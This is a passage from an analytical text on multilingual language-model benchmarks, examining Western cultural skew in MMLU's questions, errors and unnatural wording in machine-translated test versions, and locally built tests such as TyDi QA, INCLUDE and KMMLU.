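The annotators' instructions defined cultural and geographic knowledge broadly. Philosophical concepts, logical fallacies and references to liberal or conservative attitudes all counted as cultural, and imperial units counted as geographic. The theory of evolution and the rules of soccer did not count. Some of these choices are debatable, since logical fallacies are the same in every culture, and philosophy students in many countries study Hume even though his ideas are Western in origin.

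Some tagged questions can also be answered without the tagged knowledge. One of the paper's examples of a dialect question asks about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American expression for a small family firm. Anyone who knows what an opportunity cost is can pick the right answer without knowing the expression. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, similarly reports that many of its items marked as culturally specific can be answered from the rest of the text.

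Annotators agreed unanimously about Anatomy and disagreed most about Moral Scenarios. All 50 Moral Scenarios questions were still labeled sensitive. Singh and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the subject's instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

### What the labels showed

Based on the annotators' votes, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% needed only geographic knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge, and 0.5% only knowledge of a dialect. Another 10.6% needed both geographic and cultural knowledge, and 1.5% needed all three.

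For each cultural question, annotators also chose a culture from a list. The shares below leave out questions with more than one culture.

| Culture | Share of culture tags |
|---|---|
| Western | 86.5% |
| South Asian | 4.0% |
| East Asian | 3.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.7% |
| Latin American | 1.3% |
| African | 1.1% |
| Indigenous | 0.7% |

The smallest shares represent only a few questions. Two-thirds of the Indigenous tags were for the United States and one-third for Micronesia, which is the split three questions would give. The Latin American tags divide in sixths among Bolivia, Mexico, Honduras and Peru, which suggests six questions. These are too few to measure a model's knowledge of Indigenous or Latin American cultures.

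The region tags are similarly concentrated, with 84.9% going to North America (64.5%) and Europe (20.4%). The United States alone accounts for 73.9% of the questions on Western culture and 89.6% of the North American region tags, while Canada accounts for 0.8% of those tags. A high score on MMLU's culturally sensitive questions is therefore mainly evidence that a model knows about the United States, not that it has broad cultural knowledge.

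The differences between subjects are very large.

| Category | Questions read | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |
| Other (Global Facts and Miscellaneous) | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
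| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 30 sensitive questions for STEM, but only the 23 in its table fits the total of 792.)

Every question in World Religions and Moral Scenarios was sensitive. Twelve subjects, including Clinical Knowledge, Computer Security and Econometrics, had no sensitive questions. The figure for medicine was low even though many of those questions come from the American licensing exam. A question from an American source evidently isn't always about America, and most of what a doctor has to know is the same in the United States and in Dhaka.

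### What share of the full test?

About 24% of the MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues sampled require knowledge of the West. People often quote the figure as 28%, but that includes questions about India, Iraq and everywhere else, and only about 85% of the tags were Western, North American or European. Singh and colleagues encourage the higher figure in the version of the paper published in 2025, where they list among their contributions the finding that 28% of the sampled questions "require Western-centric knowledge".

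The 28% is also the share in the labelled sample, not in the full test. Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from every subject, but MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a study of how similarly models behave in different languages, reports 1,552 questions across three subjects in philosophy and ethics and 1,951 across four in government and law. These seven subjects are among the most culturally sensitive, and they make up 12% of the labelled sample but about 25% of the full test.

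The group sizes allow a rough correction. The table below gives each group the sensitive share of the closest category in the previous table.

| Subject group | Questions | Share applied | Estimated sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science | 2,419 | 2.4% | 59 |
| Biology and medicine | 2,222 | 5.4% | 121 |
| Economics and business | 1,461 | 18.0% | 263 |
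| Psychology, sociology, geography, global affairs | 2,001 | 34.7% | 694 |
| History, government, law, philosophy, logic | 4,533 | 68.0% | 3,082 |
| Total | 12,636 | | 4,219 |

The estimate is 4,219 / 12,636, or about 33%. It is approximate because subjects within a category differ, the groups don't match the categories exactly, and the groups leave out about 1,400 questions. The direction of the correction is still fairly safe, because the humanities make up a much larger share of the full test than of the sample.

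If 85% of these questions concern the West, as in the sample, about 28% of the full test depends on knowledge of the West, so the popular misreading may happen to be roughly correct.

All these figures depend on the annotators' broad definition. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much narrower one to check MMLU in 61 languages. GPT-4o looked for cultural shifts, meaning cases where translation makes a question inappropriate for its new audience or changes the right answer. It flagged 18,058 of 873,946 translated questions, about 2%. The two results are compatible. A question about American contract law has the same answer in Thai as in English, so it passes the narrower check, but a Thai lawyer would have no reason to know the answer. The 2% is useful for judging whether translations are usable, but the larger figure better describes what knowledge the test rewards.

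In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the labels with GPT-5.2, with only partial success. They adjusted the model's instructions on some of the labelled questions and then tested it on 217 others, about half of which were sensitive. Its labels matched the human ones in 73.3% of cases, while guessing would match about half. It missed 38% of the sensitive questions and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the agnostic ones. During the adjustment, it tended to overlook Western philosophical terms and unstated American context.

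GPT-5.2 did much better on questions originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, where its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 90.6% of the time. Some of the difference may be because American exam questions often rely on a US context without naming the country, while a question about a Danish election names Denmark. The human labels for MMLU may also be less reliable, given the broad definition and the rule on ties.

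### Do rankings change?

If a third of a test depends on knowledge of one part of the world, the test might rank models wrongly for users elsewhere. To check this, Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 42 languages. They ranked the models on all 2,850 labelled questions, then separately on the 2,058 agnostic ones and the 792 sensitive ones, and counted how many models changed rank compared with the full sample.

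On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the culturally agnostic questions and 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and four on the agnostic ones, while in English four changed rank on each set. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings, and they recommend reporting the two scores separately.

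The changes are small. The paper also counts the total number of places that the 14 models moved in each language. On sensitive questions, this total averaged 7.3, or about half a place per model. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a total movement of 7.3 places means that about four to seven of those pairs swapped order, so at least 92% stayed in the same order.

#### A comparison that favours the agnostic questions

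The difference between 5.7 and 3.4 is weak evidence about culture because the full sample serves as the reference, and 72% of it consists of the agnostic questions. A ranking on those questions is bound to resemble a ranking on the full sample.

The size of this effect follows from simple algebra. Let *A* be a model's score on the agnostic questions, *S* its score on the sensitive ones and *T* its score on the full sample. Then

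T = (2058*A* + 792*S*) / 2850,

and therefore

*A* − *T* = 0.28 (*A* − *S*) and *S* − *T* = 0.72 (*S* − *A*).

Every model's score on the sensitive questions is 2.6 times as far from its full-sample score as its score on the agnostic questions is. Likewise, the gap between any two models changes 2.6 times as much from the full sample to the sensitive questions as from the full sample to the agnostic ones. This would be true even if the labels had been assigned at random, so some extra rank changes were to be expected on the smaller, sensitive set. A fair comparison would count the rank changes on many random sets of 792 questions, but Singh and colleagues don't report one.

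#### Chance

A set of 792 questions is also small enough for close models to change places by luck. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 792) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. On the 2,058 agnostic questions it is 1.0 point.

Because the models answer the same questions, comparing two of them is somewhat more precise than it would be if their scores were independent. Suppose one model is truly one point better, and only one of the two is right on 20% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2 / 792), again about 1.6 points, and the better model will score lower about one time in four. In a ranking of 14 models, several pairs are likely to be this close.

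Testing in 42 languages doesn't remove this problem, because the 792 questions are the same in every language. The changes in rank did follow a pattern. Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, fell three places on the sensitive questions in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish, while Cohere's own Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise. But a set of questions that happens to suit one model may well suit it in translation too.

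#### Subject or culture?

Even a real change in rank might have nothing to do with culture, because the two sets of questions differ in subject matter. Humanities and social sciences make up 82% of the culturally sensitive questions and 29% of the culturally agnostic ones, while STEM makes up 3% and 45% respectively. A model whose developers concentrated on mathematics would rank lower on the sensitive questions in every language, regardless of what it knew about American culture.

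*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a method from educational testing to find questions on which model families perform differently even when their overall ability is the same. With Meta's Llama as the reference, the method flagged 42.9% of the questions for the Mixtral family, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. For all three families, the flagged share was more than seven percentage points higher in STEM than in other subjects. Models of equal overall ability thus have different strengths throughout MMLU, most often in the subjects with the least cultural content, so dividing the test by subject in almost any way could change how they rank.

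Later results with more models suggest that the order is fairly stable. Thellmann and colleagues tested 29 models on MMLU in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish, and describe the rankings on sensitive and agnostic questions as "highly stable". Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.91 and 0.94. At 0.91, about 4.5% of model pairs are in opposite order. The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and such large differences in size make a stable order more likely. The result is less informative for choosing between two leading models, where a small shift would matter.

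The rankings are therefore poor evidence of a cultural effect. They also could not show whether a model is unusually good at questions about other cultures, because nearly all of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions are about the West.

### Why models did better on the sensitive questions

One might expect lower scores on questions that need cultural knowledge, especially in translation. In the full sample, the opposite happened.

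| Models | Agnostic | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Mid-size | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Large | 61.6% | 66.8% |

Singh and colleagues attribute this to the mix of subjects. The sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models in 2024 generally did better than in STEM and medicine. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, averaged 66.4% across subjects, scoring below that in most STEM subjects and above it in most humanities subjects.

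Some invented scores show how a mixture can reverse a result. Suppose a model gets 75% of agnostic and 70% of sensitive questions right in the humanities and social sciences, and 55% and 50% in everything else. It does five points worse on sensitive questions in both groups. With the actual proportions of subjects, however, its totals are

agnostic: 0.29 × 75 + 0.71 × 55 ≈ 61%,

sensitive: 0.82 × 70 + 0.18 × 50 ≈ 66%.

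The sensitive questions look five points easier, although they are five points harder within each group.

Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version of the test, largely removes this problem. It has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each language. Singh and colleagues dropped the 14 subjects in which all the questions were of one kind. They took five questions of each kind from most of the other subjects, and smaller equal numbers where fewer were available. The models they tested on this version generally scored lower on the sensitive questions. This is better evidence of a cultural effect than the rankings are, because history questions are now compared with other history questions.

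*The Art of Asking* (2025) found a gap in the same direction with five newer models, each trained on synthetic data prepared in a different way. On the Lite questions in English, German and Spanish, all five scored between 3.0 and 7.2 points lower on the sensitive half. The gap was smallest for the model whose training prompts had been adapted to particular cultures, as one would expect if missing knowledge was part of the cause. But each half has only 200 questions, so the standard error of the gap is about 4.6 points in any one language. The five models also answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

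Some of the gap may also come from errors in the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* matched 5,984 questions with an earlier error check, which had flagged 4.70% of the STEM questions and 6.98% of the others. Models scored much lower on flagged questions, as expected when the official answer is wrong. Because Lite's two halves are matched by subject, they should contain roughly equal shares of these errors, unless sensitive questions are more likely to have errors than agnostic ones in the same subject.

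Cohere's *Global MMLU* page lists 23 languages for the third version of Lite, including the newly added Oriya and Tajik, and mentions that leading AI companies use the benchmark. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the project "does not introduce new culturally-specific questions". The Tajik version therefore shows how well a model answers MMLU's questions in Tajik, and the cultural knowledge they require is still mostly American.

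## Does translating a benchmark close the gap?

Translation can close only part of the gap. A translated benchmark keeps the original's subjects, questions and answer key. Translating MMLU into Somali allows testing a model in Somali, but it doesn't add questions about Somalia.

The main argument for translating a benchmark is that the questions stay the same, so scores can be compared across languages. Suppose a model scores 90% on an English exam and 70% on an exam that Nigerian teachers wrote in Yoruba. The model may be worse in Yoruba, or the Yoruba exam may be harder. If the Yoruba exam were a sound translation of the English one, harder questions could not explain the gap. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, list comparable scores and low cost as benefits of automatic translation, but add that the comparison is unreliable until people have checked the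 translations.

### Who translated the main tests

For XQuAD, professional translators put 1,190 SQuAD questions and their passages into ten languages, including Hindi, Thai and Turkish. MLQA instead uses untranslated passages from each language's Wikipedia, chosen because they contain a sentence with the same meaning as one in English Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote English questions about these sentences, and professional translators put the questions into six other languages. A fact could therefore enter the test only if English Wikipedia had it too. Barth and Rehm report that XTREME, a collection of tests in 40 languages, later extended both datasets to all 40 with an in-house translation program.

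OpenAI paid professional translators to produce MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 14 languages. Global MMLU covers 42 languages, including English, and combines machine and human translation. To build it, Singh and colleagues first ran MMLU through Google Translate. They chose it over a language model partly because models tend to favour text they produced themselves, so a test translated by GPT might inflate GPT's score. The amount of human work after that depended on the language.

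| Source of the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| Google Translate, with edits by paid professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| Google Translate, with edits by volunteers | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
| OpenAI's MMMLU | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
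| Google Translate alone | Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |

The last row contains eight of the 13 languages that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, but only three of the 17 high-resource languages other than English. So humans checked the translations least in the languages where machine translation is least reliable.

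Even the edited versions are mostly machine output. Editors changed 7,565 questions, 36.9% of those they reviewed. This implies that they reviewed about 20,500 questions, roughly a tenth of the total in those 15 languages. The smaller Global MMLU Lite is safer in this respect because people translated or edited all of it.

Two other collections were translated entirely by machine. Okapi (2023) contains MMLU and three other tests, translated into 26 languages by ChatGPT. EU20 (2024) contains MMLU and four other tests, translated into 20 European languages by DeepL, a commercial translation service.

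### What leading models score

AI companies report results on these tests when they release new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, in June 2026. In the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*, a reader's summary lists 93.2% on Global MMLU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, a test that draws on local exams. *Section 6*, an online summary of results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives 92.67% on MMMLU. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so these are not its latest figures.

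Scores this high leave little room for improvement. The error check mentioned earlier flagged about 5% of MMLU's STEM questions and 7% of the others, and a translation keeps any wrong answers from the original answer key.

An average of 93% can still hide a weak language. Only two of MMMLU's 14 languages, Swahili and Yoruba, are low-resource by Singh and colleagues' classification. A model that scored 94% in the other twelve and 85% in these two would average

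(12 × 94 + 2 × 85) / 14 = 92.7%.

Anyone who wants to know how well a model works in Yoruba needs the Yoruba score.

### Errors in the translation

A mistranslated word can make a question impossible to answer. In one question from the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, all the options are countries or other political territories, and the correct one is Turkey. The translation uses *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country, so a model that knows the answer will not find it among the options.

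The example comes from *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), which examined 12 tests that developers use for Icelandic. Three team members, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, read a random tenth of each test, up to 250 items. They labelled each item valid, flawed (for example, with a grammatical mistake) or severely flawed (with a wrong answer or a very poor translation).

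The machine-translated tests did badly. In the sample from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, none of the three raters found a valid item. Fewer than 10% of the MMLU items were valid. Two Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, both came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in one 20% of the items were valid and 37% severely flawed, while in the other 55% were valid and 7% severely flawed. One published item in the worse version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. By contrast, the raters found no severely flawed items in WinoGrande, a test of common sense that people had translated and adapted for Iceland.

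These rates are approximate. The raters often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They agreed poorly on MMLU, HellaSwag and the worse version of ARC, although for HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The MMLU sample had only 28 items. Human translation does not guarantee quality either. The Belebele paper states that experts translated the benchmark without machine help, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic translators used machine translation at least some of the time, because the text confuses turkey, the bird, with Turkey, the country, a mistake no fluent speaker would make.

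Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, used programs instead of people to check EU20 on a much larger scale. They found that 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. DeepL apparently struggled with options that were sentence fragments. They then used three language models to mark translation errors, and counted a translation as clean if at least two of the three marked no errors.

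| Test | Valid in Icelandic, according to people | Clean in EU20, according to models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 20% and 55% (two versions) | 72.6% |
| MMLU | under 10% | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | not included | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | not included | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 19.3% |

Both studies rank HellaSwag last and ARC first among the machine-translated tests they share. The percentages are hard to compare, because EU20 doesn't include Icelandic, the translations come from different systems, and the Icelandic raters counted even a spelling mistake as a flaw. A model acting as judge may also overlook errors that a native speaker would notice. In the EU20 check, the choice of test mattered more than the choice of language. Danish, Dutch and Swedish had more clean translations than Latvian or Bulgarian, but the differences between HellaSwag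 and ARC were much larger. The models judged that between 74% and 88% of the mistranslations, depending on the test, damaged the meaning.

Errors of this kind make a model look worse in a language than it is. Suppose translation ruins 10% of a four-option test so thoroughly that a model can only guess on those questions. A model that would otherwise score 90% then gets

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 25 = 83.5%,

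and the lost 6.5 points look like a weakness in the language.

*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios, each question describes two actions and asks which are wrong. The Latvian translation turned the option "Not wrong, wrong" into "Not wrong, not wrong", which duplicated another option. The paper reports that such mistranslations affected 6% of the data and widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2%.

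### Unnatural wording

A correct translation can still sound foreign because it keeps traces of the source language, which linguists call translationese. One MMLU question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme. In Latvian, the answer has to agree with the word for "ocean", the object of the sentence, so "blue" should be *zilu*. The translation program gave the dictionary form, *zils*, and did the same with the other three options. A Latvian would have understood these options, but a Latvian teacher wouldn't write them that way. Etori and colleagues' Latvian editor corrected all four.

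The translation program sometimes leaves English words in place. One question in the worse Icelandic version of ARC is supposed to be about which protist is a bi-flagellate autotroph, a single-celled organism with two tails that makes its own food. The program left "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English and translated "protist" as the Icelandic word for an antibody. A student who reads only Icelandic wouldn't understand the question, but a model might recognise the English terms, choose the right organism and get credit for Icelandic it didn't need.

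Unnatural wording can therefore lower scores by confusing a model that has learned from natural text, or raise them by helping one that depends on English. Barth and Rehm suggest that professional editing can reduce the problem. Ingimundarson and colleagues worry that, over time, developers who improve their models on these tests will train them to handle unnatural Icelandic. The risk is greater in a small language because there is less natural text to outweigh the unnatural text.

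### Imported content

Even a perfect translation doesn't change what a question is about. Because MMMLU contains all of MMLU's subjects, its Yoruba version includes questions about American law, although most Yoruba speakers live in Nigeria, which has its own legal system. In Etori and colleagues' random sample of 500 questions, 57 came from Professional Law, more than from any other subject.

One question in that sample is which policy "the Fed" might adopt to counter a recession. The Giriama translation keeps the word "Fed", a nickname for the American central bank, without explaining it. The correct answer is buying bonds, and two of the wrong ones, cutting taxes and raising public spending, are the government's job. The question is about what central banks do, so a translator could replace "the Fed" with "the central bank" with almost no loss of meaning.

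A better translation would not fix the Columbus question. Its answer is "blue" because an American rhyme says he sailed "the ocean blue" in fourteen hundred and ninety-two. The Giriama option *buluu* is an accurate translation, but it doesn't rhyme with anything in the question, and a Kenyan child has no reason to know the American rhyme.

Adapting questions to local life also weakens the argument for translation, because the adapted questions no longer match the English ones. Adaptation can introduce errors too. The better Icelandic version of ARC replaces most personal names with Icelandic ones, which is harmless when the people are invented. But in a question about Louis Pasteur's method for reducing bacteria in milk, it credits the method to Louis Guðmundsson.

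In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues tried to measure how much unfamiliar content affects scores. They hired people to translate WinoGrande into eight African languages, and asked two native speakers of each language whether a typical speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. About a fifth of the sentences were translated acceptably but failed this check. In one, two women disagree over whether "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written.

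They then compared the scores of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on the two groups of sentences. Since some sentences are odd in any language, they also compared its scores on the English originals and subtracted that difference. After this adjustment, GPT-4o scored an average of 3.0 points higher on the sentences that seemed normal to local speakers, across 11 languages, including three with earlier translations. But the figure ranged from −2.3 for Igbo to +15.6 for Sepedi, and in four of the languages the advantage was no larger than in English. Unfamiliar content may make questions harder for models, but the effect was small on average and varied widely between languages.

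### Answers memorised in English

Translation also gives little protection against contamination. Copies of MMLU have been online since 2020, so a model may have been trained on its questions and answers in English. When tested on a Yoruba translation, the model may pick the option that matches the memorised English answer, even if it could not have worked out the answer in either language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues which showed that contamination in one language can carry over to another.

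An invented example shows the effect on the gap between languages. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in English and 50% in Yoruba by its own knowledge. It has also memorised the answers to a random 20% of the test, and recognises all of these questions in English and four-fifths of them in Yoruba. Its scores are then

English: 80 + 0.20 × 20 = 84%,

Yoruba: 50 + 0.16 × 50 = 58%.

Memorisation adds four points in English and eight in Yoruba, because the model was getting more questions wrong in Yoruba without it. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 26, although the model hasn't learned any Yoruba. Searching the training data for the Yoruba questions would not reveal the memorisation, because the data contained only the English versions.

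### Human translation into smaller languages

A benchmark carefully translated by people can show how much worse a model performs in a language that developers rarely check. For WinoGrande, Alhanai and colleagues hired a translator for each language, a second person to correct the work and two more to judge the result. The translators and correctors could use machine translation but had to check its output. The correctors changed 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona, so the quality of one translator's uncorrected work can vary widely. For three medical subjects from MMLU, a professional firm supplied translators with experience in the field. The whole project covered eight languages and cost about $40,000, including quality checks.

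The table gives GPT-4o's scores in 2024. The average covers the eight languages plus Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, and Belebele is included for comparison.

| Test | English | Average of 11 African languages | Afrikaans | Bambara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83.9% | 64.8% | 79.7% | 50.2% |
| MMLU College Medicine | 84.4% | 66.6% | 84.4% | 38.2% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 89.8% | 70.6% | 87.2% | 40.0% |
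| MMLU Virology | 60.2% | 48.2% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Belebele | 95.9% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 38.3% |

The average gap from English was between 12.0 and 19.9 points, but it varied widely by language. Scores in Afrikaans, which is closely related to Dutch and has far more text than the other languages, nearly matched those in English. In Bambara, a language of Mali, GPT-4o did no better than guessing on WinoGrande's two-option questions. Few of the medical questions depend on Western culture, so Western content is unlikely to explain much of these gaps.

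Etori and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. One native speaker translated their 500 questions into Giriama, and a native Latvian speaker edited a machine translation for the Latvian version.

| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 70.7% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 75.6% | 53.2% |
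| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% |

These models scored within 13 points of each other in English, but their scores spanned 35 points in Giriama. DeepSeek-V3 was four points ahead of GPT-4o in English and about five behind in Latvian. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of two to four points, so small differences mean little, but the wider spread in Giriama is clear. A developer choosing a model for Latvian users could not have learned from the English test that GPT-4o scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 in Latvian, and this is a strong reason to translate benchmarks.

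These models date from 2024, and the 2026 averages above suggest that the gaps have narrowed a great deal in the languages of MMMLU and Global MMLU. Neither test includes Bambara or Giriama. The gaps also don't show whether a model failed to understand a question or lacked the fact needed to answer it.

### Agreement with human judgements

Another way to judge a translated test is by whether it ranks models as speakers of the language do. Wu and colleagues ran 30 models on eight translated tests in five languages and compared each test's ranking with the one from users' votes on Chatbot Arena as of the end of December 2024. The table gives the rank correlations for six of the tests, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

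| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |
| ARC | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| HellaSwag | – | 0.684 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.811 |
| Global MMLU | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| XQuAD | 0.110 | – | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.154 |

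They also tried CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams, and found a correlation of 0.682 in Chinese, well above the 0.473 and 0.487 for the two translations of MMLU. They conclude that local tests are crucial and that translation is not enough.

The comparison between local and translated tests uses only one language and one local test, and it is imprecise. With 30 models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.487 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.72, which includes 0.682. The difference between the tests is somewhat more certain than this interval suggests, because both tests used the same models. All five languages have plenty of text, so the study provides no evidence on low-resource ones.

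The other rows of the table are a bigger problem for the conclusion. ARC and MGSM are also translations, and both matched Chinese users' rankings better than CMMLU did. HellaSwag had by far the most translation errors in the studies above, yet it matched the rankings much better than Global MMLU, which people had partly corrected. XQuAD was professionally translated and had the lowest correlation. The subject and format of a test therefore seem to affect the correlation more than the origin or quality of its text. A badly translated test may still rank models well if the errors lower all their scores about equally.

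Agreement with Chatbot Arena also doesn't measure cultural knowledge. In a sample of requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, Wu and colleagues found that writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in every language they examined, and that reasoning and programming were also common. A model could therefore please these users without knowing much about their countries.

The high correlations for ARC and MGSM support translating science and mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language than other skills do, and so suffers less from translation. Questions in these subjects also contain little American content, as the labels on MMLU's STEM questions showed. The main problem is translation error, which affected over 40% of the arithmetic problems in EU20 according to the model judges. Native speakers can correct such errors, so a translated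 test that an Amharic speaker has checked is a good way to find out whether a model can do algebra in Amharic.

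## How are culture-specific tests built, and what do they find?

A translated test can show whether a model does algebra in Amharic, but not how well it answers questions about Ethiopia. Testing cultural knowledge requires questions from the culture itself and answers that its members accept. Test-makers have turned to curious speakers, local exams, researchers writing in their own languages, surveys of residents, and experts with marking schemes.

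Many of the published scores are for models from 2024 or 2025 and are now out of date. The newest scores, from 2026, are for INCLUDE, Global PIQA and the Indian exam test MILU.

### Questions from people who want to know the answer

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote questions while looking at the answer. They tended to reuse the passage's words, so a program could often find the answer by matching words. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) instead collected questions from people who had not seen the answer and wanted to know it. The test has 204,000 questions in 11 languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and none of the questions are translations.

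1. A speaker of the language reads the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and writes a question that this text does not answer. The link can be very loose. After reading that an apple is a fruit, someone might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.
2. A Google search, limited to Wikipedia in that language, finds an article that may have the answer.
3. An annotator marks the paragraph that answers the question and, if possible, a short answer within it, or records that the article has no answer.

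One Bengali speaker asked what sapodilla tastes like. English texts seldom mention this fruit, so a test translated from English would be unlikely to include the question.

The method reduced word matching. In a version of the test that resembles SQuAD, English questions share an average of 0.38 words with the text around the answer, compared with 1.52 in XQuAD, whose questions come from SQuAD.

To check quality, native speakers read a sample of each writer's questions, and annotators had to score at least 90% on a training task before they could mark answers. Linguists then examined 200 Finnish and Russian examples. They judged 92% of the marked paragraphs and 93% of the short answers correct, but only 85% of the "no answer" labels. In the other 15%, the annotator had missed an answer.

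Multilingual BERT, a small model from before the chatbot era, averaged 50.5 on short answers, compared with 70.1 for a single human annotator. These scores are dated, but the finding on how often Wikipedia had an answer is more lasting.

| Language | Questions with an answer in the article | Average article length |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76% | 14 kilobytes |
| Russian | 64% | 27 kilobytes |
| English | 50% | 30 kilobytes |
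| Bengali | 38% | 13 kilobytes |
| Telugu | 28% | 7 kilobytes |
| Korean | 26% | 12 kilobytes |
| Swahili | 24% | 5 kilobytes |

The method's main weakness is that the questions reflect what Swahili speakers want to know, but the answers can come only from Swahili Wikipedia. Three-quarters of the Swahili questions have no answer there, so for these the test can check only whether a system detects that the answer is missing. The SQuAD-like version drops these questions, which may well include much of the local knowledge that the method was good at bringing out.

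### Local exams

Building a test from exams takes less work because teachers and officials have already written the questions and the answer key. The largest collection is Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues' *INCLUDE* (2024), with 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. These figures describe the first version, which INCLUDE-2.0 has since followed. The questions come from school and university exams, professional licensing exams, and tests for permits such as driving licences. A typical item is a legal question whose correct answer depends on the country, so a Greek exam and a Russian exam would have different keys.

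Programs extracted about 60% of INCLUDE's questions from documents and web pages, and native speakers compared them with the originals and corrected mistakes. The other 40% come from older tests, such as ArabicMMLU and its Chinese, Turkish and Persian counterparts. A developer who reports scores on both INCLUDE and ArabicMMLU may therefore be counting some questions twice.

Romanou and colleagues class 65.6% of the questions as depending on the region in some way. But they labelled whole exams because labelling each question would have cost too much, so a question about the French Revolution in a Greek history exam would count as Greek cultural knowledge. Almost half of the regional questions are in a catch-all category for subjects such as business, where local practice might matter. Only 18.8% of all questions concern local laws, rules or procedures, and 16.4% concern culture or history.

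Models are compared on a smaller set of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language. GPT-4o scored about 77% on it in 2024, much lower than the 90.5% reported for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

#### Korean and Arabic versions of MMLU

Several countries have their own counterpart to MMLU. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *KMMLU* from Korean exams. They used a program to collect 371,002 questions, removed duplicates and badly formatted items, and kept 35,030. The questions include how far an apartment building's outer wall must be from the road and what caused a gas explosion in the city of Daegu.

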